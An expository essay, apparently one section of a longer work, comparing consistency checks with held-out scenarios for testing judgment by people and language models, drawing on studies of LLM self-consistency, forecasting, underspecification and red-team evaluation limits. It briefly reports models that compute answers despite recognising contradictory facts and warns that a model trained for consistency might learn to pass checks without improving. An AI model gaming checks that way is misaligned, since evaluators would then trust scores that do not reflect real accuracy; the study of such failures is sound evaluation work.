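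Someone who worries that an AI system will pursue a harmful goal wants to know whether its actions across many different tasks serve one purpose. The critics are right on the main point, that repeating one task with a known correct answer can't reveal this. The measure still has a narrower use, because an error that changes between attempts is easier to catch by trying again than one that stays the same.

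### Whether more capable models are more coherent

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Utility Engineering* that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models get larger. They described each model's choices with one score per option plus random noise. Chawla and colleagues later ruled out this kind of explanation for the seven models they studied. The two findings are compatible, because scores plus noise might describe larger models better than smaller ones without fully describing any of them.

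Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote *The Hot Mess of AI*, had proposed the opposite in 2023. He asked five people to rank 60 humans, other organisms, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six other people to rank them by coherence. Within each category, the raters judged the more intelligent entities less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that people may see incoherence in behaviour they don't understand.

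Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence fell on easy general-knowledge questions as Qwen3 models got larger. On the hardest questions, it stayed about the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors, but bias fell faster than variance, so their error-incoherence rose.

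*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* points out that error-incoherence fell on four of five groups of questions as Gemma 3 models got larger. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors replied that it rose with intelligence in three settings, including the survey and the small networks. The survey is weak support because its raters judged a much vaguer kind of coherence. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent in their revised summary.

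In a test for actual contradictions, *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that the strongest models were the most consistent, but that size alone was a poor guide to consistency. Lin, Tao and colleagues asked 12 models to compare items by date and places by location. They looked for the order that best fit each model's answers and counted the answers that contradicted it. On the three lists of dates, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1% and 10%, where lower is better, and Llama 3 8B scored between 24% and 27%. Qwen3-235B scored between 21% and 63%, although it has about 30 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B.

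Buchanan and Foster tested two sizes of model in each of two families, which makes the comparison fairer. The larger models' choices were slightly more transitive, with scores rising from 0.957 to 0.983 for Qwen 3 and from 0.994 to 1.000 for Llama 3.1. But adding the inferior third portfolio changed the larger models' odds more, and scores on that test fell from 0.644 to 0.322 for Qwen 3 and from 0.920 to 0.763 for Llama 3.1. This may only be because the larger models had stronger preferences. The test measures changes in the odds, and the same relative change in how much a model values two options changes the odds more when its preferences are stronger.

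The stock forecasts are the best evidence against a simple link between capability and coherence. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, had the most coherent forecasts of the 15 models, ahead of much newer and more capable ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. However, all the models ran with their default reasoning settings, so some may have used less reasoning on each question.

More capable models should become more coherent on questions with correct answers if they get nearly all of them right, since correct answers can't contradict one another. This argument doesn't apply to judgments about jokes or investments. It also gives little reason to expect coherent forecasts of next-day stock returns, which remain hard to predict however capable the model is.

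### The need to vary training

None of these comparisons between models shows whether a lack of validation causes contradictions, because the models differ in size, training text, training methods and reasoning, and the auditors did not vary the feedback the models received. A model with incoherent stock forecasts may have had no feedback on such forecasts, or a lot of feedback that did not help.

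The differences between models may depend on how the auditor words the prompt. Adding one sentence about a gut feeling made GPT-OSS-120B much more incoherent, without any change in its training. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that they have not shown that the 15 models would rank in the same order under other conditions.

Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose investments according to a fixed formula, with a different attitude to risk for each copy. Both copies became much better at treating identical portfolios equally. Only the copy trained to be almost indifferent to risk also improved on the other two tests. The more cautious copy's transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.958, and its score on the test with an inferior third portfolio fell from 0.920 to 0.800.

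This experiment shows that training can make models more or less consistent, but it did not test the effect of validation. The researchers trained the copies to match a formula and gave them no feedback on how the investments performed.

Researchers could directly test whether feedback from outcomes removes contradictions by training three copies of one model. They would train the first on forecasts and their actual outcomes. They would train the second for just as long on the same questions, but to reproduce the original model's forecasts, so that it got practice without learning the outcomes. The third would get outcomes for only some kinds of question. The researchers would then ask all three copies new sets of linked questions in separate sessions. If feedback removes contradictions, the first copy should contradict itself less than the second. The third would show whether partial feedback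 removes contradictions or creates new ones between the kinds of question it covers and those it leaves out.

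## Whether consistent answers are more likely to be right

If a set of answers fails a consistency check, at least one of them is wrong, but a set that passes can still be wrong because false answers can agree with one another. Researchers disagree about whether passing is still a reason to trust the answers, and about whether people and machines would do better if they contradicted themselves less.

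### Two standards for good judgment

Many economists and decision theorists treat coherence as the test of rational belief. The decision analysts Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa, for example, call it a mistake to judge a decision by its outcome rather than its reasoning, because a sensible decision can turn out badly through bad luck.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues judge a heuristic by how well it works in the environment where people use it. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) compares two sets of beliefs about AIDS. Someone who gives a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is coherent. By one estimate, some 330,000 people died because a similar belief in South Africa's government delayed a treatment programme. Someone who gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't is incoherent, but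 would have started the programme.

Everyone in this dispute can accept that coherence is not enough to make judgments rational. Amos Tversky and Kahneman, whose experiments exposed many contradictions in people's judgments, wrote in 1974 that probabilities need more than internal consistency to be rational. The practical disagreement is over whether incoherence harms people and whether it is a sign that they are wrong.

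### The search for costs

Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for people who had suffered from their contradictions. They found 107 articles on money pumps and transitivity, none of which showed anyone repeatedly losing money because of cyclic preferences. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related effects, only four tested whether reversals cost people money. In one of these, the reversal rate fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds in which the experimenters exploited it. The researchers also asked roughly 1,000 specialists for examples of harm from incoherence, received ten suggestions, and thought only one deserved a closer look.

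Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that few researchers have looked for harm from inconsistency, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that it is harmless. Their four experiments show how quickly people learn when someone keeps taking their money, which is weak evidence about a magistrate whose contradictory decisions harm other people.

They also argue that sensible behaviour can look inconsistent. A polite dinner guest who never takes the last piece of fruit will leave a single apple in the basket but take one if there are two. The guest is following one consistent rule, but the second apple seems to change their preference between an apple and nothing, much as an inferior third portfolio changed language models' choices. The example is better evidence that testers can misdescribe the options than that contradictions are useful.

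Stronger evidence that contradictions can be useful comes from an experiment with more than 800 people. Those who violated expected utility theory and changed their preferences over time earned more on average than those who did not, even after the experimenters allowed for attitudes to risk. However, earning more is different from having accurate beliefs.

### Economists on prostate screening

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) measured accuracy directly in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, their interviewer approached men who looked at least 40 and asked them about prostate cancer. Of the 133 who took part, 123 were economists.

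The interviewer first asked each man to estimate the chance that an American man will be diagnosed with prostate cancer in his lifetime and the chance that he will die of it. The published figures were 17.7% and 2.8%. Each man's inaccuracy was the distance between his answers and these figures.

The interviewer then described men in their fifties who have no symptoms and take the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, for the first time. About 5% of them test positive, and about 2.5% have cancer. The interviewees had to estimate the chance that such a man has cancer if he tests positive, and the chance that he tests positive if he has cancer.

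The first of these two answers must be half the second, because of every 1,000 such men, 50 test positive and 25 have cancer. If 17 men are in both groups, the chance of cancer given a positive test is 17/50, or 34%, and the chance of a positive test given cancer is 17/25, or 68%. A different overlap would change both of these published figures but not their ratio. Someone who answered 10% and 20% would therefore be consistent but badly wrong.

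Among the 125 men with usable answers, the correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.04. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.13, which rules out a strong link but not a weak one. The 24 men whose ratio was exactly right were, if anything, less accurate. Their estimates of lifetime risk were typically off by a factor of about 3.5, compared with 2.5 for the others.

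Berg and colleagues measured consistency and accuracy with different questions so that neither score would depend on the other. The study therefore tests whether people who answer consistently about the PSA test also know more about lifetime risk. It provides less evidence on whether checking answers for consistency can find errors in those same answers.

Their data suggest that a consistency check can catch wrong answers. Forty-five men made a gross error, such as putting the chance of cancer after a positive test above 50%, which is impossible because at most 25 of the 50 men who test positive can have cancer. These 45 men typically put the chance at about 66%, while the other 80 typically put it at about 30%, much closer to the published 34%. The gap is partly due to the definition of a gross error, since any answer above 50% counts as one and is also far from 34%. But a consistency check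 catches wrong answers in this same way, by ruling out impossible ones. On the other question in the pair, the chance of a positive test given cancer, the two groups were about equally close to the published figure on average.

### Giving coherent people more weight

Other researchers have used coherence to decide whose forecasts to trust. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) describe the usual method in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. Researchers ask each person for several related probabilities, then find the coherent set closest to those answers. The further the answers are from that set, the less weight that person gets in the group's average.

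Suppose one clerk gives a defendant an 80% chance of appearing in court and a 20% chance of failing to appear, while another gives 60% for both. The second clerk's nearest coherent answers are 50% and 50%, at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.141. One formula sets each person's weight at e^(−10 × distance), which is 1 for the first clerk and 0.24 for the second. The weighted average of their coherent answers gives the defendant a 74% chance of appearing, compared with 65% if both clerks count equally. If the 10 in the formula were 100, the second clerk would have almost no weight.

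*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* applied weights of this kind to nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. The weighted forecasts were significantly more accurate than forecasts that were made coherent but not weighted. Giving some people's answers more weight therefore improved accuracy beyond any benefit from making the answers coherent.

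*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* applied the method to general knowledge. In two experiments, 58 students judged linked statements on 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Collins and colleagues reanalysed these answers along with those of 2,858 people who had estimated probabilities from statistical information. Weighting by coherence improved accuracy in both kinds of task, but the formulas that most favoured the most coherent people sometimes made the group less accurate.

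### How both findings can be true

Collins and colleagues suggest two ways in which coherence can be linked to accuracy. In some tasks, people have all the information they need and the right answer follows from it by the rules of probability, so anyone who breaks those rules will get the answer wrong. In other tasks, coherence is a sign of knowledge. A student who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will say 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for one or the other, and the first two numbers add up to the third without any effort. A student who is guessing may give 60%, 50% and 70%, which don't add up.

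Neither explanation applies well to the economists. They could make their two answers about the PSA test consistent by noticing that 2.5 is half of 5, which takes no knowledge of how many men die of prostate cancer. Collins and colleagues likewise found that coherence on one task predicted accuracy on another only to a limited extent, and that coherence was less useful when the way of asking made it trivial to achieve.

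They also criticise earlier studies that found no consistent link. These studies had too few participants to detect a moderate correlation. Opposite errors also added up in their accuracy scores but cancelled out in their coherence scores, so someone whose probabilities totalled 120% on one question and 80% on the next could look perfectly coherent.

Even if coherent people are only slightly more accurate on average, giving their answers more weight may improve a forecast that combines thousands of answers. But such a small difference would be a poor reason to trust one coherent economist over an incoherent one.

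The method can fail when people share a mistake. A student who is sure that Aldrin was the first person on the moon will also give coherent answers. The method will give that student's answers as much weight as those of a student who knows the truth.

### Rejecting evidence that doesn't fit

People also use coherence to decide which evidence to believe. In 2011, physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Many colleagues suspected an error because the result conflicted with relativity, and the cause turned out to be a faulty cable connection. But after Robert Millikan published a slightly wrong value for the electron's charge in 1913, physicists spent decades playing down better measurements that disagreed with his.

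Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulated this strategy. They use "coherence" to mean how strongly beliefs support one another, not just whether they obey the rules of probability. Their simulated learners estimated how clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass were related. Some accepted all the evidence, while others rejected any batch that made their picture of the world less coherent.

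Rejecting evidence that conflicted with their beliefs helped learners when random errors affected a quarter or more of the observations and their initial beliefs were fairly accurate. When some of the evidence was systematically biased, rejecting conflicting evidence nearly always hurt, though often only slightly. In some of those runs, the learners who rejected evidence moved away from the truth while the others moved towards it. Coherence is therefore a better guide when errors are random than in settings like the typhoid ward, where the errors are all in the same direction.

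### Language models that contradict themselves less

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency could serve as an early sign of a language model's accuracy, because nobody can score long-range forecasts for years. They used two sets of questions, one from forecasting websites and one from news articles, whose outcomes were already known but came after the models' training data ended. For each forecaster, they compared the average violation on each consistency check with the Brier score.

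The table gives the correlations when the researchers measured violations by the profit a trader could guarantee from them. A positive number means that forecasters who contradicted themselves more tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of two conditional probabilities | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
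| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Average over whether another event happens | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two checks at the top were good signs of accuracy on both sets of questions. This may be partly because a forecaster can't pass them by always answering 50%. The negation check was a fairly good sign of accuracy on one set but a misleading one on the other, where the correlation was −0.36. With so few models, that correlation could easily be due to chance.

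The correlation also depends on how violations are scored. The check in the second-to-last row requires the forecast for A to equal the average of the forecasts for A if B happens and if B doesn't, weighted by the probability of each. On the website questions, this check's correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.77 when the researchers scored violations by how far they exceeded ordinary sampling error.

Paleka and colleagues warn that better models may simply be better at both forecasting and consistency. They also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Those correlations were 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, so MMLU predicted forecasting accuracy nearly as well as all ten consistency checks combined, though not as well as the conditional probability check. The same explanation could account for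 the 0.91 correlation that Andrews and Sarkar found for stock forecasts.

These are also correlations across forecasters. They may help someone choose between two models, but they don't show that a given model's consistent forecasts are more accurate than its inconsistent ones.

### Repairing the answers

If consistency caused accuracy, making a forecaster more consistent should make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Before answering a question, their program generated a related one, such as its negation, and asked the model for both forecasts. It then replaced the two forecasts with the coherent values that a trader betting against them would choose, and returned the new value for the original question. They repeated the process up to four levels deep.

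Averaging the answers to a question and its paraphrase doesn't automatically make them consistent. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program averages the first two to answer the original question, giving about 55%, and the last two to answer the paraphrase, giving about 65%. Inconsistencies between a question and its negation were easier to repair, probably because negating a question twice leads back to the original.

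The repaired forecasters did better on the checks used to repair them, and improved further with more levels. One repaired for both negation and paraphrase did well on both. But the forecasters did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The experiment was preliminary and used only one model, because each extra level made it more expensive.

This is compatible with the theorem that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast does better, because the theorem is about the total penalty across all the linked questions. Moving forecasts of 60% and 60% to 50% and 50% always lowers the total, but if the defendant appears, the forecast on the question about appearing scores worse. The guaranteed gain is also small for ordinary violations, just 0.005 for forecasts of 55% and 55%.

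Paleka and colleagues also warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better. They suggest having an adversary look for new checks that the model is likely to fail.

A set of answers can usually be made coherent in several ways, and some of these give much more accurate answers than others. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) tested two systems, Jev and Laya, that sort requests into categories. One dataset had 150 specific categories in ten broad groups. Joy asked each system to choose among all 150 directly, then asked for the probability of each group and of each category within its group. Multiplying these gives another set of probabilities for the 150 categories.

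Either set of answers is coherent if everything else is derived from it. Switching from the direct answers to the multiplied ones lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3. A consistency check could detect that the two sets disagreed, but choosing the more accurate set required knowing the correct categories. On another dataset, the switch made Laya 9.2 points more accurate but widened the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 4.6 points to 12.4.

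### Legal deadlines

Asking all the questions together is a simpler way to remove contradictions. *Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) tested this on seven British employment law cases in which a tribunal had ruled on whether a worker's claim arrived in time.

The researchers asked each model six questions per case, including the deadline, the filing date, how many days late the claim was and whether it was in time. The answers constrain one another, so the number of days late, for example, must equal the filing date minus the deadline. The table shows the results for two models when the researchers asked the questions in separate requests and in a single request. Some totals are below seven because they could not read every answer.

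| Model | Requests | Cases with a contradiction | Correct rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Separate | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Single | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Separate | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Single | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

The contradictions disappeared, but accuracy fell. If a model's context includes its own wrong deadline, the model may calculate its other answers from that deadline, much as shoppers who started from an arbitrary price kept their later prices consistent with it.

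The fall in accuracy is weak evidence that single requests make answers less accurate. For GPT-5.4, the difference was one case. Only one of the real claims was in time, so a program that always answered "late" would have done at least as well as either model. The results are better evidence for the narrower point that contradictions can disappear without any improvement in accuracy.

A different check in the same study did find errors. Zhyrko and colleagues asked for a ruling and the working behind it. In two of the seven cases, GPT-5.4 correctly worked out that the claim was late but then ruled that it was in time. Across three GPT models, the ruling contradicted the working in 6 of 21 responses. A lawyer could have spotted these contradictions without knowing what the tribunal had decided.

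The researchers also built a program that calculates every answer from the same few dates. They didn't score its consistency, because its answers cannot contradict each other. The answers can still be wrong. In one case the program calculated the deadline from the wrong event, and all its answers would have been consistent with that wrong deadline.

### When a pass is informative

Passing a consistency check is evidence of accuracy only if accurate forecasters pass more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose half of a group of forecasters know their subject, and 95% of those pass the check. If only 10% of the others pass, a forecaster who passes has about a 90% chance of knowing the subject. If 80% of the others pass, the chance is only about 54%, barely above the 50% chance before the check.

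The inaccurate forecasters will pass more often if the tester asks the questions together, supplies numbers that make the answers consistent, or has already adjusted the answers to pass that check. A pass is stronger evidence of accuracy when the questions are asked separately, the link between them is hard to spot, and cautious answers such as 50% would fail. Even then, a pass doesn't distinguish people who know the truth from people who reason well from one false belief, as the typhoid physician did.

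Failing a consistency test is informative in either case because it sets a minimum on the error, but passing doesn't limit how large the error can be. The person who was 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS would have passed despite being about as wrong as possible.

A tester can estimate how strongly passing the check indicates accuracy by running it on questions with known answers and comparing how often accurate and inaccurate forecasters pass. The estimate applies to other questions only if they are similar. The correlations for negation changed sign between two sets of questions about events in the same few months of 2024, so even a small change of setting may make the estimate wrong.

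## Testing rules on held-out scenarios

A tester needs situations with known answers to find errors that are consistent with one another. A held-out scenario is a situation that the tester keeps out of learning, with an acceptable answer fixed in advance.

### Why a random sample of past cases is not enough

The usual approach is to set aside a random share of past cases, learn a rule from the rest, and score the rule on those held out. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source. The approach therefore tests the rule only in the setting where it was learned.

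If the personnel manager from the earlier example randomly sets aside 100 of 500 employee records, none of them will show how well a rule works for applicants who score below 10, because the firm never hired any such applicants.

A better test is to hold out a whole kind of situation. A hospital with scans from five types of camera can train a model on four of them and test it on the fifth, then repeat this with a different type left out. The same approach works for courts, years or kinds of offence. But a magistrate can't unlearn the assault cases of the past ten years, and outsiders rarely know what text a language model learned from, so the tester has to write new scenarios for both.

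Doing well on a fifth camera is good evidence about a sixth only if the sixth is no stranger than the fifth was.

### Equal scores, different rules

D'Amour and colleagues showed how much testing on a random sample can miss. They call a training method underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on ordinary test data. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed, then determine which model it produces.

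Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for *D* days. Infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early data determine only that difference. β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

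The researchers also trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting numbers. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

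Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease differed more in accuracy on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave probabilities that matched the true frequencies about equally well for each of the four familiar camera types, but not for the new one.

These networks are old, but when choosing a test, it still matters whether a fault makes copies of a model disagree or is shared by all of them. If copies disagree, a tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the answers. Pairs of the image networks gave different answers for 25% of ordinary photographs of certain objects and 51% of photographs that showed the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Comparing copies would not have exposed the fault in a skin-cancer network that D'Amour and colleagues mention. The network relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around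 suspicious spots, and any copy trained on the same photographs would have had reason to do the same. Testing it on photographs without ink would reveal the problem.

### Writing the scenarios

Suppose a magistrate who learned to decide bail in a city is about to move to a rural district. The tester first describes the new setting, including the defendants, their likely charges, and what the magistrate will know about them. These defendants may live further from the court than those in the city, and more of them may do seasonal work.

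The tester can use the differences between the two settings to choose which features to vary. If the features are charge, attendance record, employment and distance from court, with three values for each, there are 81 combinations. Nine well-chosen scenarios are enough to include every pair of values from any two features, and 27 are enough to include every combination of values from any three.

The tester should deliberately write several scenarios in which two rules conflict, such as a rule to release defendants who have never missed a hearing and a rule to hold those charged with violence. Random sampling is a poor way to find such cases. If 2% of defendants fall under both rules, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none.

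The tester must also decide which answers are acceptable before seeing the magistrate's decisions, because a confident wrong answer can be persuasive. A scenario may have several acceptable answers, or the right response may be that the file doesn't contain enough information. Past outcomes can't provide every answer, since nobody knows whether the defendants held in jail would have appeared in court. The tester could ask several experienced judges to decide each scenario independently, then drop the scenarios they disagree about. That makes the scoring fairer, but it removes some of the hardest cases.

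Each scenario should then have near-variants. Some change details that shouldn't matter, such as the defendant's name or the order of the facts. Others change a fact that should alter the acceptable answer, such as by adding a missed hearing. D'Amour and colleagues call comparisons between such variants contrastive evaluations. These comparisons work much like the consistency checks described earlier.

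The tester needs a fresh set of scenarios that nobody uses to improve the rule. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a rule on the same 100 scenarios and keeps the best one. If every version is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 87% on average through luck, but it will average 80% on a fresh set. Once the team uses the fresh set to choose or correct a rule, that set is no longer held out, and the team needs another.

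### What a perfect score proves

Even if the magistrate gets all 300 scenarios right, the true failure rate could be above zero. If it were 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent scenarios would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the general formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side-effect. After *n* independent cases without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

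1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This is 0.99% for 300 scenarios, 3.0% for 100, and 9.5% for 30. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same answer, and drug regulators use this shortcut, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

The limit applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the test scenarios. Testing a rule on three hundred files drawn at random from a city court reveals little about how it would perform in a rural one. Testing it on scenarios written to be difficult doesn't measure its failure rate on ordinary cases either, though a perfect score on them is encouraging.

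The limit also applies to the average failure rate across all situations. If 1% of defendants fall under two conflicting rules, and the magistrate gets every one of them wrong and everyone else right, the overall failure rate is only 1%. To learn how the magistrate handles these defendants, the tester needs enough scenarios about them to calculate a separate limit.

### Three hundred variants of ten templates

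Because writing 300 different scenarios is hard work, a tester may instead write 10 templates and produce 30 variants of each by changing names, dates and sums of money. If the person or system under test treats all the variants of a template alike, the 300 results count as only 10. The formula then gives a limit of 26% instead of 1%.

Usually the variants are neither identical nor independent. Statisticians measure how alike they are with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results for variants of one template are no more alike than results for different templates, and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* variants per template, the tester divides the number of scenarios by

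1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

to estimate how many independent scenarios they are worth. The table applies this to 300 passes on 10 templates.

| Correlation within a template | Equivalent independent scenarios | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 11 | 24% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The middle rows are approximate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that the correction describes how much an average varies, so it gives only a rough estimate of this kind of limit. A tester who saw no failures can't estimate the correlation from the results, because they are all the same, and has to estimate it from similar tests in which some answers were wrong.

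Questions generated from the same rule can be highly correlated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on industrial maintenance, using about 45 questions generated from each rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation within a rule was about 0.9. This reduced the effective number of questions by a factor of about 40, to roughly 130, and three leading models with similar scores were statistically indistinguishable.

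The correlation between questions in the same group is often lower. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recalculated the margins of error for Anthropic models on three tests with grouped questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct margin was three times as wide as the one that treated the questions as independent. On another reading test, it was only 10% wider.

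Asking the same question repeatedly helps the tester measure instability, but it doesn't add independent scenarios. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question before calculating a margin of error.

### Questions that models must get right every time

Near-variants are still useful, because a rule that works on one version of a problem may fail on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 short questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same underlying logic.

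The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score counts a family only if a model gets all four questions right on all four attempts. On this score, the five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

A drop of this kind is partly arithmetic, since 16 correct answers are harder to get than one. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors had been scattered at random, it would have passed about 0.978^16, or 70%, of the families. It passed 92.4%, so its errors must have been concentrated in a few families. This helps users who can learn which kinds of question to avoid, but trying again is less likely to help with those questions.

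The stricter score doesn't distinguish instability from a rule that works for some variants and reliably fails for others. A model fails the whole family of variants whether it gives different answers to one question or the same wrong answer every time. A tester has to look at the individual answers to tell the two cases apart.

The results also overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts. At least three of four people also had to answer it correctly. People averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' 96% to 98%. The human average isn't comparable with the 86%, which requires 16 correct answers.

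The exam follows much of the advice above. The researchers wrote new questions instead of reusing published ones, and they keep 432 of the 544 private so that nobody can train on them. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that they calculated the margins of error by resampling whole families of four related questions, so that those questions weren't treated as independent. But the exam is weak evidence about how the same models would handle a bail file, because it covers single questions and about 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures.

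### Tax cases with contradictory facts

The correct response to a held-out scenario may be to refuse to answer. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, started with 91 written cases in which a model has to calculate someone's US federal tax. From these they made 78 faulty cases by removing a necessary number, such as the taxpayer's income, and 108 by inserting a sentence that contradicted one of the facts. In one of the 108, a married couple called Alice and Bob filed a joint tax return according to one sentence and separate returns for the same year according to another.

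The researchers instructed the models to return a tax bill, or nothing if the facts did not determine one. On the original cases, four of the six models came within 10% of the correct bill 89% to 97% of the time. When a number was missing, these four almost never gave the original answer. But when the facts conflicted, they gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time and declined to answer at most 15% of the time. For example, GPT-5 mini calculated a bill of $6,621 for Alice, the same as before the researchers added the conflicting sentence.

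The researchers then gave the same models the same cases in a separate request and asked only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. The four accurate models reported 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini correctly described the conflict over Alice and Bob's filing status. The models could recognise most of the contradictions but did not act on them when calculating the tax. The required format left no room for comments, so a model that noticed a conflict but decided to make a best guess could not mention it.

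Accuracy on the original cases did not reveal this behaviour, and testing on a random sample of well-formed tax cases, however large, would not have revealed it either.

Repeating the calculation was also a poor test. Checking whether three attempts at the same case gave different results flagged only 11% to 35% of the contradictions. Four of the six models ran on a setting that minimises random variation, so repeats might catch more on other settings. But they can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. For the same reason, taking the most common of many answers helps only if that answer is right, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains.

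Sadowski and Chudziak used the check as a safeguard by withholding the tax bill whenever the model reported a contradiction. The six models then declined to answer 70% to 83% of the contradictory cases, and their accuracy on the original cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points.

The check was less reliable as a general test of whether a case was sound. The models reported a missing fact in about 80% of the original cases, often because the text left out details that a strict reader might want. They also caught far fewer conflicts about dependants than about filing status. This may be reasonable, because a child counts as a dependant only under certain conditions, so someone can have a child and no dependants.

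The statistical warning about templates also applies here, because the 108 contradictory cases came from only 59 originals, with up to five cases from a single original.

### Choosing between the two methods

The tax study combines both methods. The researchers had planted the contradictions, so they knew the acceptable answer. But someone without that knowledge could still have noticed that a model calculated a bill from facts it elsewhere called contradictory. The table compares the two methods.

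| | Held-out scenarios | Consistency checks |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester needs | Acceptable answers, fixed in advance | Related questions whose true answers must fit together |
| What a failure reveals | Which answer is wrong | That at least one answer is wrong |
| Errors that agree with one another | Can catch them | Misses them |
| Questions nobody can answer yet | Can't use them | Can use them |
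| Common cause of false alarms | A mistake in the acceptable answers | A faulty link between the questions |
| What limits the number of tests | The work of establishing answers | The work of verifying links |

The typhoid physician's forecasts would have passed a consistency check but would probably have failed a held-out test on patients he hadn't touched. Consistency checks are the only test available today for a forecast of stock returns ten years ahead.

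When both methods are possible, a tester can use consistency checks to choose which decisions the experts review. Suppose a magistrate makes 1,000 decisions and the checks find 40 conflicting pairs, with no decision in more than one pair. Experts who work out the right answers for those 80 decisions will find at least 40 errors and learn which rule to change. They should also review a random sample of the decisions that passed, because the checks can't detect errors that are consistent with one another.

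Held-out scenarios can miss very rare failures and situations that nobody thought to include. They can also miss a mistake if the people who write the acceptable answers make the same one. The physician would have passed if his own students had written the answers by looking at the patients' tongues.

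## What testing cannot settle for open-ended systems

Nobody can list in advance the situations that an open-ended system will meet, and future situations may differ in kind from past ones. ONCOCIN's rules for Cytoxan doses had only three yes-or-no conditions, so a checker could go through all eight combinations, and the rules were not open-ended. A magistrate can't list every possible case, because next year's defendants may face charges that don't exist yet. People can ask a language model about anything they can put into words.

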